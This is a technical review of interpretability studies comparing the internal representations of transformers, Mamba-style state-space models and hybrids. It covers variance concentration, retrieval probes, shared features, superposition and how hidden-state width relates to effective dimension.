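Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B, and Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B. They ran 1,500 passages of educational web text through each model and recorded the residual stream at every layer, which gave about 500,000 token vectors per layer. The state-space models had a higher RankMe than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers. The transformers had much lower IsoScores, and their first principal component accounted for much more of the variance. Llama 3 and Qwen2 followed the same pattern as the other transformers. RankMe changed with model size, but the other two measures hardly did.

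The very long first-token vectors that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in transformers could explain much of this contrast. Each passage has only one first token, so these vectors make up 0.3% of all the vectors. But if they all point the same way and are 100 times as long as the others, they account for about 97% of the total squared length. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz don't report the measures without first tokens, but their plot of sentences about facts shows a similar contrast. If that plot uses the same token as their other experiments on facts, few of its vectors come from first tokens, so first tokens may not fully explain the contrast.

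### What attention layers do in a hybrid

The hybrid Jamba2 lets researchers compare attention and Mamba layers within one model. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the first principal component's share of the variance rose at each attention layer and declined over the Mamba layers that followed. RankMe fell at the attention layers.

Their text also states that IsoScore rose there, which is probably a slip for "fell". A higher IsoScore means more even variance, but the abstract, the figure caption and the conclusion all describe a shift toward one dominant direction. Such a shift is also hard to reconcile mathematically with a rise in IsoScore. IsoScore rises and falls with the participation ratio, which can't exceed $1/p_1^2$, where $p_1$ is the first component's share of the variance. If $p_1$ rises to 0.9, the participation ratio is at most 1.23. For smaller shares, $p_1$ and IsoScore could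 both rise if the remaining variance became more even, but that would tend to raise RankMe too.

The study concludes that attention is the main cause of the concentration. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also supports a link to attention but reports a different order of events. In hybrids that combine full attention with recurrent layers, the largest coordinate of the token that receives the most attention peaked immediately before a full-attention layer. In models with one attention layer in every 12, this was true in at least 99.4% of cases for each of the five recurrent designs. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models, including Nemotron-H and Zamba2, which combine attention with Mamba-2 layers.

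Su and colleagues also trained small hybrids from scratch with a single attention layer at an early, middle or late position. The spike moved with the attention layer, which is good evidence that the layer's position determines where the spike forms. When attention layers are closer together, the large values persist between them. In a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, the average value between two spikes was 18% of the smaller spike when one layer in 12 used attention, and 78% when one in three did. The ordinary transformer is the limiting case, since every layer has attention and the large values last through most of the middle layers.

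The spikes also affect performance. Deleting only the four largest coordinates at the input to each attention layer lowered average accuracy on downstream tasks by 22% to 64%. The token's vector evidently grows in preparation for attention and shrinks afterward.

If such vectors dominated the variance in Jamba2, the first component's share should peak before each attention layer, not after it. Su and colleagues didn't test Jamba2, however, and one token's largest coordinate differs from the variance across all tokens. An offset of one in the layer numbering could also produce the discrepancy. Recomputing Jamba2's measures without the most-attended token, and recording the residual stream before and after each attention layer, would test these explanations.

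### Compression and facts

A more even spread doesn't necessarily mean that a model stores more information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this by training an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a hidden state into $r$ numbers and then reconstructs it, for each layer. They replaced one token's hidden state with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Pythia's and Mamba's predictions changed by similar amounts across layers, except at the last layer, where Mamba's changed much more.

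The paper describes the two capacities as "tightly matched", which is somewhat too strong. With the last layer excluded, the two models' curves had a correlation of 0.86 at $r = 64$ and 0.91 at $r = 512$. A stricter measure of agreement, which also penalizes differences in level, was 0.64 and 0.83. The models therefore agreed least when the bottleneck was narrowest, where a difference in capacity would matter most.

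The next experiments used Wikipedia sentences that express facts of 41 types, such as the continent a place is on or a person's occupation. The researchers trained probes of limited rank to identify the object of each fact. Both architectures needed similar ranks for similar accuracy. Removing the highest-variance components, or keeping only those, also affected the probes similarly in both. The dominant direction in transformers therefore doesn't seem to carry a disproportionate share of this information.

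However, the researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the object. In a sentence about Western culture in Europe, the probe has to predict "Europe" from the vector at "Europe", so it can succeed by recognizing the word the model has just read. The experiment shows that both architectures store word identity in similarly small subspaces, but it doesn't test whether they can recall a fact. Testing recall would require reading the hidden state before the object appears.

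### Shared neighbourhoods, early in training

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz then compared Pythia and Mamba directly. Whitened CKA was much higher for facts of a single type than for general web text. The gap remained without whitening, when the average CKA between best-matching layers was 0.78 for facts and 0.52 for web text. Sample size probably doesn't explain the gap, because the transformer's low participation ratio keeps the chance level of unwhitened CKA low.

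Repeated words might explain some of the similarity between the models' representations. There are only a few continents, so many facts whose object is a continent share the same one, and any model that groups identical words will arrange these facts similarly. The study used each fact only once, but different facts can still share an object. Comparing only facts with different objects would show how much similarity remains without this repetition.

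Neighbour overlap was measured on 10,000 tokens of web text, using the ten nearest neighbours of each token, so the chance level was 0.001. Overlap was high between Pythia and Mamba at similar relative depths, and Falcon and FalconMamba showed the same trend. In both architectures, neighbourhoods also changed considerably from early to late layers, and these changes ran in parallel.

Pythia's saved checkpoints show when this agreement develops. After 5,000 training steps, or about 4% of training, Pythia matched the finished Mamba by both CKA and neighbour overlap, and was about as similar to Mamba as to its own final version. Its IsoScore and first-component share took about 25% of training to settle, and its RankMe rose and then fell. The early agreement suggests that CKA and neighbour overlap mostly capture things a model learns quickly, such as which words are alike. Skills that appear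 later in training could differ between the architectures without affecting these scores much.

### Diversity within one text

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, compared six transformers, nine recurrent models (including Mamba, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet) and six hybrids. They gave each model 2,000-token inputs from seven datasets and computed the effective rank of each input's token vectors from singular values, as in RankMe. They divided this rank by its maximum possible value, so 1 means that the tokens spread evenly over all available directions.

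| Model or group | Peak rank | Share kept at last layer | Last layer, trained | Last layer, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.470 | 93% | 0.444 | 0.12–0.21 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.558 | 35% | 0.201 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Gated DeltaNet-1.3B | 0.431 | 92% | 0.407 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Transformers, average | 0.476 | 87% | 0.416 | 0.07–0.23 |
| Recurrent models, average | 0.493 | 55% | 0.274 | 0.65–0.71 |
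| Hybrids, average | 0.495 | 56% | 0.281 | 0.63–0.69 |

Mamba's drop in the final layers is consistent with the finding that state-space models lose their RankMe advantage there. But recurrence alone doesn't cause the drop, because DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, which are also recurrent, keep over 90% of their peak. The hybrids keep anywhere from 15% (Falcon-H1) to 83% (Qwen3.5), so their average doesn't represent a typical hybrid.

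The last column gives the range over three ways of replacing trained weights with random ones. With random weights, the recurrent models' outputs are on average much more diverse than the transformers', whereas after training they are less diverse. The comparison is uneven because two of the three methods also randomized the token embeddings of the recurrent models and hybrids. However, the recurrent models still had more diverse outputs under the third method, which left the embeddings unchanged, averaging 0.66 compared with 0.10 for transformers. Mamba's low diversity at the last layer is therefore a result of training.

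Hoang and colleagues also measured how smoothly hidden states change from one layer to the next. For each coordinate, they measured the distance from the midpoint of its values in the two neighbouring layers, averaged these distances, and divided by how much the coordinate varies over all layers. A lower ratio means a smoother path. Deeper models tend to have lower ratios because they take more steps, so only comparisons at equal depth are fair. Among models with 24 layers, the recurrent ones scored 0.244 to 0.263, the transformers 0.289 to 0.324, and the hybrids 0.180 to 0.194. But RecurrentGemma, a hybrid with 26 layers, scored 0.318, so adding attention to a recurrent model doesn't have the same effect in every model.

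### Finding an answer in a long prompt

The same study tested whether the answer's location in the prompt can be decoded from a model's hidden states. In key–value retrieval, the prompt lists 35 pairs of random strings and asks for the value that belongs to one key. In multi-document question answering, one of 13 documents contains the answer. The study trained a linear probe to predict the position of the right pair or document from the hidden state of the last prompt token. There were 11 possible positions in the first task and seven in the second, so chance accuracy was 9% and 14%, respectively.

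| Model | Key–value peak (layer) | Loss at last layer | Documents peak (layer) | Loss at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 99.8% (15 of 32) | 13.8 | 63.9% (11 of 32) | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% (10 of 32) | 0.2 | 75.8% (15 of 32) | 23.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 70.7% (41 of 64) | 23.6 | 46.5% (36 of 64) | 13.6 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 79.8% (26 of 64) | 24.7 | 44.6% (10 of 64) | 14.6 |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | 99.9% (37 of 64) | 9.2 | 58.8% (38 of 64) | 19.4 |
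| Nemotron-H-8B | 98.6% (29 of 52) | 5.0 | 66.5% (30 of 52) | 25.9 |

All 21 models peaked before their last layer on both tasks, usually between one-third and two-thirds of the way up. The loss toward the output doesn't distinguish state-space models from transformers. On key–value retrieval, transformers lost an average of 15.8 percentage points and recurrent models lost 15.5, but the recurrent models started from a much lower peak.

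The recurrent models fell behind mostly when the answer was in the middle of the prompt. For those answers, average accuracy on key–value retrieval was 41% for recurrent models, 88% for transformers and 98% for hybrids. With documents, it was 15% for recurrent models, barely above chance, compared with 52% for transformers and 43% for hybrids.

Mamba2 and Mamba2Attn are the best-controlled comparison because they have the same training data and number of layers and are nearly the same size, but only Mamba2Attn has attention layers. At the last layer, the probe found the right key–value pair 90.8% of the time in Mamba2Attn and 55.1% in Mamba2. Yet on this task the two models kept similarly small shares of their peak token diversity, 11.7% and 10.0%. Attention seems to make the answer's location easier to read without making the token vectors more diverse, so the shape of the representations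 is a poor guide to retrieval.

A limit on the recurrent state may contribute to the deficit. In one head of a Mamba-2 layer, the weight of an earlier token $j$ in the output at token $t$ is

$$T_{t,j} = \Delta_j\,(c_t \cdot b_j)\,a_{j+1}a_{j+2}\cdots a_t$$

Here $b_j$ and $c_t$ are vectors of $N$ numbers that control writing and reading, $\Delta_j$ sets the strength of the write, and each $a$ is a decay factor. For any position $s$ between the two tokens, the expression splits into a dot product of two vectors of length $N$:

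$$T_{t,j} = (a_{s+1}\cdots a_t\,c_t)\cdot(\Delta_j\,a_{j+1}\cdots a_s\,b_j)$$

The first vector depends only on the later token and the second only on the earlier one. If the coefficients are held fixed, the matrix of all such weights across position $s$ therefore has rank at most $N$. Attention weights have no such limit. But models have many layers, each with many heads, so we can't predict from this bound alone how many pairs a model can track.

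An earlier version of the paper varied the length of the prompt. The table shows probe accuracy at the last layer.

| Task and model | 300 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key–value, Pythia-2.8B | 94.4% | 95.2% | 90.5% | – |
| Key–value, Mamba-2.8B | 88.5% | 78.9% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| Documents, Pythia-2.8B | 97.5% | 57.4% | 47.4% | – |
| Documents, Mamba-2.8B | 97.5% | 44.1% | 27.7% | 14.6% |

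Longer prompts contain more pairs or documents, so the probe may also have had more candidate positions, which would lower accuracy in both models. The gap between the models at a given length is more informative, and it grows on both tasks as prompts lengthen from 300 to 2,000 tokens.

These probes show only whether the answer's location is readable. A model could carry the requested value to the last token without recording where it came from.

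### Five models at their final layers

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba-1.4B with four transformers of 1 to 2 billion parameters: Pythia, Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and OLMo. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts, averaged each text's token vectors, and measured how often the most similar other text was the same in two models. This measure is neighbour overlap with $k = 1$, and its expected value by chance was 0.006.

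At the final layer, the four pairs that included Mamba matched least in both sets, averaging 0.23 and 0.31, compared with 0.39 and 0.47 for pairs of transformers. OLMo may not belong in the group because it answered no question correctly in later tests and its output barely depended on the question. Leaving it out wouldn't change the order, since every Mamba pair scored lower than every transformer pair.

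The gap was almost zero at 75% of the models' depth. At the last layer, the neighbourhoods in Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo changed considerably and in similar ways, while those in Mamba changed much less and in a different direction. These results agree with the close match that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found between Pythia and Mamba at similar depths, and suggest that the disagreement between Mamba and the transformers arises mostly at the output.

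The difference between the architectures' final vectors may lie more in how the information is arranged than in its content. Gabriel and colleagues fitted a linear map from each model's final vectors to those of every other model. They then tested, on 32 unseen texts, whether each text's mapped vector was closest to the other model's vector for the same text. The most accurate of the 20 maps, at 97%, was between Mamba, a state-space model, and SmolLM2, a transformer. A linear map can stretch and rotate the space, which a direct comparison of neighbours doesn't allow.

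Averaging over tokens may also have affected the results. Mamba's last-token vectors separated the types of text better than its averages did, so the method may understate Mamba's similarity to the other models. In the transformers' middle layers, two principal components held 98% to 99.8% of the variance, compared with 10% to 20% in Mamba's. A long first-token vector alone could produce such high percentages. If it is 1,000 times as long as the other tokens' vectors, it adds 100 times their length to the average of a ten-token text and 50 times their length to that of a 20-token text, so the largest component would mainly reflect text length.

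### Features shared by Pythia and Mamba

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to something recognizable, such as a particular phrase. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens.

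| Best match for Pythia's features | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features, 99th percentile of the average | 0.196 |

The first two rows show how much matches can worsen even when the architecture stays the same. Mamba's average is only 0.044 lower than the second Pythia model's. This may slightly understate the difference, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many features to choose from. Matched features also tended to lie at the same relative depth.

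The best-matched features, with correlations near 1, typically respond to a single token, and the correlation declines as features become more complex. Pythia models with different seeds showed the same decline, so Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

The researchers also traced how Mamba continues a repeated pattern, which is a form of retrieval. If "Elizabeth Brown" appeared earlier in a text, a model can predict "Brown" after the next "Elizabeth". In transformers, one attention head records which token came before each token, and another uses that record to find and copy the continuation. Mamba does something similar with different components. A short convolution combines the two tokens, and the recurrent state stores the result until the first token reappears. Replacing the recurrent state in layer 17 of 24 lowered the correct token's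 score the most. Mamba stores the pair one token late, at the token after "Brown", and the researchers don't know why.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report the more extreme result that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature in Pythia-70M. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was, and counted scores above 0.35 as aligned. But they chose this threshold after seeing the scores, which all lay between 0.234 and 0.412, and they had no random baseline.

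Such scores can arise without any shared meaning. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would score about 0.38:

$$\frac{0.55^2}{0.55 + 0.55 - 0.55^2} \approx 0.38$$

All but three of the 12,288 features scored between 0.35 and 0.412, which is also suspicious because the correlations Wang and colleagues found varied widely. The narrow range would make sense if the features were active very often, and reporting how often each one is active would test that. Without those frequencies, the 99.98% figure adds little to the better-controlled result.

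### Spread out or almost parallel

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, report that the vectors Mamba-130M produces for different sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. They recorded a different tensor from the studies that found an even spread, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

| Study | Model | Vectors recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Mamba-1.4B, FalconMamba-7B | Residual stream, all tokens, every layer | Variance more even than in transformers |
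| Hoang and colleagues | Mamba-1.4B | Layer outputs, tokens of one text | Diverse in the middle, much less at the last layer |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Mamba-1.4B | Layer hidden states, averaged over each text | Two components hold 10–20% of variance mid-network, 56% at the last layer |
| Wagh and Singh | Mamba-130M | Recurrent state after the last token | Average cosine 0.9999 |

The recurrent state holds 16 numbers for each internal channel, which Wagh and Singh averaged. They don't state which of the 24 layers the state came from. The other studies used the vectors that pass between layers, and Hoang and colleagues took the last one after the final normalization.

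The measures differ too. Without centring, average cosine similarity depends on how far the vectors are from zero. A shared offset 100 times as long as the vectors' individual parts would give an average similarity of 0.9999, even if the vectors were spread evenly around it. The results could therefore be compatible even if all the studies had recorded the same tensor.

The paper is inconsistent about which vectors are nearly parallel. Its introduction attributes the cosine similarity of 0.9999 to token outputs, but its analysis attributes it to the recurrent state. One table gives 0.9999 for single-token outputs, 0.9992 for the recurrent state and 0.9966 for averaged outputs. For ten unrelated sentences, however, averaged outputs had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.453. The table may use sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark, many of which are close in meaning, but that alone seems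 unlikely to explain the gap between 0.9966 and 0.453.

A probe trained on recurrent-state vectors classified film-review sentiment with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for averaged outputs, so the recurrent state must vary with the sentence. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on a repeated pattern, changing this state in Mamba-130M also changed the prediction. Wagh and Singh nevertheless conclude that the state is effectively the same for every sentence, because a probe trained on it to judge grammaticality always gave the same answer. A shared offset probably made that probe hard to train, and subtracting the average vector first would be a simple test of this explanation.

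### Evidence about reasoning

Most of these results concern word identity, facts or retrieval. Su and colleagues included mathematics problems among their texts, but only to show that the spikes appear there too. Gabriel and colleagues come closest to testing reasoning. They combined the five models' final vectors into a shared space by rotating each model's vectors toward a common average, then tested whether a question's position in that space predicted a correct answer.

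In Pythia's representation space, neighbouring questions had the same outcome (both right or both wrong) 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, Pythia failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of the 24 factual ones correctly, so separating the two subjects would be enough to produce a high score. Among factual questions alone, the figure was 83%, not significantly different from the 77% expected by chance. With only three wrong answers in that group, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

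The shared space also worked poorly for mathematical notation. When trained on ordinary prose, it matched 30% of mathematical expressions across models (chance was 10%), compared with 90% of commands and lists. Adding mathematical expressions to the training data might help, since adding computer code and other languages improved matching for those. Still, agreement on everyday sentences may not extend to the material researchers usually use to test reasoning.

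On 30 multi-step questions, Mamba answered 40% correctly and Pythia 37%, but the two models may have reached their answers in different ways. In parity and bracket experiments, Jiang examined intermediate results in both architectures, though mostly in very small models. Repeating Curth and colleagues' family-story patching in Pythia and Mamba would extend this work to natural language. In Mamba, researchers would have to patch the recurrent state as well as the residual stream, because the recurrent state carries relations such as "sister" to later tokens.

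## How hidden-state width affects geometry and information

The Qwen3 models range in width from 1,024 coordinates at 0.6 billion parameters to 5,120 at 32 billion. Whether a wider model uses the extra room depends on what "dimensionality" means, and papers use the word for at least four quantities:

- The number of coordinates, which is the width $d$ itself.
- The number of directions with substantial variance, which the participation ratio and effective rank estimate. It can't exceed $d$.
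- The intrinsic dimension, or how many numbers it takes to specify a point locally.
- The number of features the model can store. Features can have overlapping directions, so this number can be much larger than $d$.

These quantities needn't grow together, and even two measures of the same one can disagree. Suppose the $k$-th largest variance is proportional to $1/k$ in every model, whatever its width:

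| Width | Participation ratio | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 34 | 805 |
| 4,096 | 48 | 3,138 |

A model four times as wide uses only slightly more directions by the first measure but almost four times as many by the second, because RankMe gives far more weight to the long tail of small variances.

### Effective dimension in released models

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured participation ratios in 18 transformers with 7 to 120 billion parameters and widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda took the hidden state at the last prompt token and subtracted its component along the output-matrix row for the token the model was about to predict. PCA on the rest gave a first group of directions, whose size was the rounded participation ratio. Repeating this on what was left gave a second group, and all other directions formed the remainder.

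The table gives the participation ratio of the first group in the ten instruction-tuned models, averaged over five depths. The short questions have one-token answers, and the story openings are open-ended.

| Model | Width | Short questions | Story openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 2.3 | 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 3.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 4.7 | 15.5 |
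| Mixtral 8×7B | 4,096 | 5.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 12.8 |

Neither column rises with width. Llama 70B is twice as wide as Llama 8B but has the same value on the short questions. The eight base models ranged from 2.9 to 7.2 on those questions, with no trend. In the instruction-tuned models, the second group averaged 10.5 and the rest ranged from 33 to 65, also without growing with width. Ten models are too few to detect a weak trend, since a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, but growth in proportion to width would have been obvious.

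The number of prompts doesn't explain the low values. With the 224 short questions used, the approximation of Chun and colleagues corrects a measured ratio of 4 to about 4.1. The bias is larger for the remainder, where the same correction raises measured values of 33 and 65 to about 39 and 92.

A bigger problem is that these prompts might give similar participation ratios in any model wide enough to represent them. The 224 prompts are 14 questions in 16 versions each, and Guda made the versions by switching on or off four features of the wording, such as a cluttered preamble or an instruction about output format. If each switch moves the hidden state in the same way for every question, wording can account for at most four directions, and the differences among the 14 questions can account for at most 13 more. According to Guda, the first group mainly reflects wording and has a participation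 ratio of about 4, while the second mainly reflects which question the prompt asks and has a ratio of about 10.5.

Guda draws a compatible conclusion, that the dimension depends on the demands of the prompts and not on the model's width. The higher values for the story openings support this. But the experiment can't show how many directions a wide model would use on prompts that vary in hundreds of ways.

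### Mixture-of-experts models

The two GPT-OSS models have the same width, although one has six times as many parameters. Their nearly equal values on the story openings suggest that adding experts doesn't by itself spread the hidden states over more directions. But on the short questions, the larger model had higher values for both the first group (3.2 versus 2.3) and the remainder (65 versus 48).

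All three mixture-of-experts models scored higher on the story openings than any dense model. Guda suggests that sending tokens to different experts preserves more distinctions in the shared residual stream. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B are the best pair for testing this, since they come from the same developer and have the same width. Mixtral's value is higher (23.4 against 15.5), but its standard deviation across depths is 12.1, and comparing one pair of models can't separate the effect of experts from that of training.

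These models are also among the narrowest in the sample, so including them could hide a trend with width. Across all ten models, the correlation between width and the story-opening values is −0.29. Among the seven dense models it is 0.17, which is still far from significant.

### Intrinsic dimension from 768 to 2,048 coordinates

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimated intrinsic dimension at every layer of six models. GPT-2, OPT-125M and Pythia-160M have a hidden-state width of 768, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1B have 2,048. In every model, the TwoNN estimate peaked in the middle layers at about 19 to 22, or 1% to 3% of the width.

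This agreement is less informative than it looks. Mabrok used about 1,800 token vectors per layer from Wikipedia text. In a 20-dimensional cloud, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times as many points, so 1,800 are too few to examine the cloud at a truly local scale. The downward bias that Schulte and Rügamer found at high dimensions would also shrink any measured difference between narrow and wide models. Because the sample includes every token position, repeated words probably influence the estimate too, as they did in Osman and colleagues' experiments.

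Larger samples and wider models would help. Guda cites a 2023 study of OPT models by Cheng and colleagues, in which intrinsic dimension stayed around 10 while width rose from 1,024 to 4,096. Together, these results make it unlikely that intrinsic dimension grows in proportion to width, but it could still grow more slowly.

### Effective rank in context compressors

*When Less is More* (2026) finds that effective rank rises with width. The study trains language models as compressors that turn each 256-token piece of text into 64, 16 or 4 vectors. A second model then tries to reconstruct the text from these vectors. The study computes effective rank from the singular values of many such vectors stacked together, as in RankMe.

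| Compressor | Width | Effective rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 857 | 84% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 1,033 | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 1,067 | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 1,134 | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 1,169 | 23% |

The paper reports 0.8455 for the first share, but 857 divided by 1,024 is 0.84. Effective rank rises by 36% while width increases fivefold. Four Llama compressors follow almost the same curve, with effective rank rising from 975 at a width of 2,048 to 1,194 at 8,192.

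These values are much higher than Guda's, partly because the measures differ. The vectors also differ from ordinary hidden states, since the compressors learned to encode a whole passage in them.

Effective rank could level off near 1,200 because of the models or because of the sample, since it can't exceed the number of stacked vectors. For example, 80 pieces of text with 16 vectors each would give 1,280 vectors, just above the highest effective ranks in both families. Doubling the number of vectors would distinguish the two explanations, because the plateau would rise only if the sample caused it.

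A higher effective rank also didn't mean that the compressor preserved more of the text. The largest compressors reproduced wording well but changed facts and relationships more often than smaller ones did. When the researchers compressed the worked examples for five reasoning tasks, average accuracy was 65.2% with the 0.6-billion-parameter compressor and 60.9% with the largest Qwen3 model.

Removing the lowest-variance directions from Qwen3-8B's compressed vectors raised its accuracy on questions about counterfactual passages from 89.3% to 91.0%, but removing more of them lowered it to 78.0% and then 73.1%. Evidently, some low-variance directions held useful information, and others mostly hurt accuracy.

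### Superposition

A model can store more features than it has coordinates if the features' directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a toy model, adapted from one by Anthropic, to study how the error caused by this overlap depends on width.

Each input activates a few of $n$ features with strengths $x_i$, and each feature has a direction $w_i$ in a space of only $d$ coordinates. The hidden state is the sum $h = \sum_i x_i w_i$. To recover feature $i$, the model takes the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. If the directions have length 1, the dot product is

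$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other active features. For random directions, the average of $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ is $1/d$, so doubling the width halves the expected squared interference. No arrangement does much better when $n$ is far larger than $d$. The largest overlap between any two directions must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

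With the 151,936 vocabulary entries and 1,024 coordinates of Qwen3-0.6B, for example, some pair must overlap by at least 0.031.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights. With little superposition, the model stores only the most frequent features. In this case, if the $i$-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the loss falls roughly as $1/d^{\alpha-1}$. For $\alpha = 1.5$, quadrupling the width would only halve the loss. With strong superposition, the model stores every feature, and the loss falls roughly as $1/d$ for a wide range of frequency distributions.

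This is compatible with a few directions dominating the variance. Suppose the features are independent, have random directions, and contribute variances $v_i$. The participation ratio of the hidden states is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_v} + \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}_v = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

If a few strong features give $\mathrm{PR}_v = 20$, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raises the participation ratio only from 19.6 to 19.9, while expected squared interference falls by a factor of four. The participation ratio mainly reflects which features vary most in the sample, whereas interference depends on the overlaps between all feature directions, including those of rarely active features.

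Near-perpendicular directions are also common in high-dimensional spaces. In the models Guda studied, a random direction would typically be 87° to 89° from the main directions of variance, depending on how many axes the comparison includes. On the short questions, Guda found that the direction of the predicted token was on average about 84° from them, and interprets this as a way of protecting the prediction from other variation. But the angle alone is not evidence that training separated the prediction from that variation, because a random direction would typically be even closer to perpendicular.

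### Evidence for the $1/d$ law in language models

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four families of released models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/d$. They then fitted the loss with

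$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\,a}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width would cut the first term by about 47%.

The overlap result is a weak test because rows with random directions would show the same $1/d$ pattern. The fit to the loss is more informative, but wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes and argue that its part of the loss may shrink at a similar rate, so the fit doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from width. Tokens are also only a convenient stand-in for features, since an intermediate result such as "Elizabeth is John's sister" has no row in the output matrix.

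The law has a lower limit even in the toy model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that below a critical width the model leaves some features out, even when all are equally frequent. Omitting a feature has a fixed cost, while storing it adds interference that shrinks with width, so storing everything pays off only in a wide enough model. If $E$ features are active at once on average, the critical width grows as

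$$d^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

Below it, the loss depends only weakly on width. Well above it, the loss is approximately proportional to

$$\frac{E^2}{d}\log\frac{n}{E}$$

for a fixed number of features. Ignoring the logarithm, a model that has to represent twice as many features at once needs about twice the width to keep the same error per active feature. The total number of features matters much less. Unequal frequencies raise the critical width but lower the loss.

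### Directions that affect the output

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tried to count the directions that affect the output, whatever their variance, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has a width of 2,304. They start from the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that gives the change in every output score for a small change in each coordinate of the hidden state. Causal dimensionality is the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, of

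$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top J\right]$$

It would equal $d$ if small changes in every direction affected the output equally.

Computing $\Sigma$ exactly takes a separate backward pass for every coordinate and input, so Sarkar and Deka estimated the number indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, and their paper calls this dictionary size "width". They used gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the output, then counted the features whose estimated effect was above a fixed threshold. The count rose from 328 to 1,427 as the dictionary grew 64-fold. A curve fitted to four of the seven dictionary sizes levels off at about 1,990, or 86% of the model's hidden-state width.

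The participation ratio of the same effect scores was about 280, so the estimate is seven times as high. But this ratio measures how unevenly effects are distributed among dictionary features, not the variance of the hidden states, so it isn't comparable with Guda's values.

The estimate of 1,990 is also very uncertain, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 545 to 5,130. The upper end is more than twice the number of coordinates. Sarkar and Deka treat the estimate as an order of magnitude, but even that may be wrong, because the method counts features and many features can share a few directions. The threshold was the top 2% of scores for the smallest dictionary, which fixes that dictionary's count at 328. A stricter threshold would give fewer features and probably a lower plateau.

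Sarkar and Deka also argue that causal dimensionality doesn't grow with model size, since Gemma-2-9B, with a width of 3,584, gave the same count of 328. They acknowledge that taking the top 2% in each model guarantees the same count. When they applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller one, the count was 336, so the strongest scores are distributed similarly. To compare the plateaus, they would need larger dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B as well.

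Guda's interventions provide less precise but more direct evidence that low-variance directions matter. Disturbing the first group of directions changed the generated text immediately and often changed the kind of response. Disturbing the second group took effect later and usually preserved the kind of response. The remainder has little variance per direction and aligns only weakly with the next token, but the models still depended on it throughout generation. A low participation ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model could work with a much smaller hidden state.

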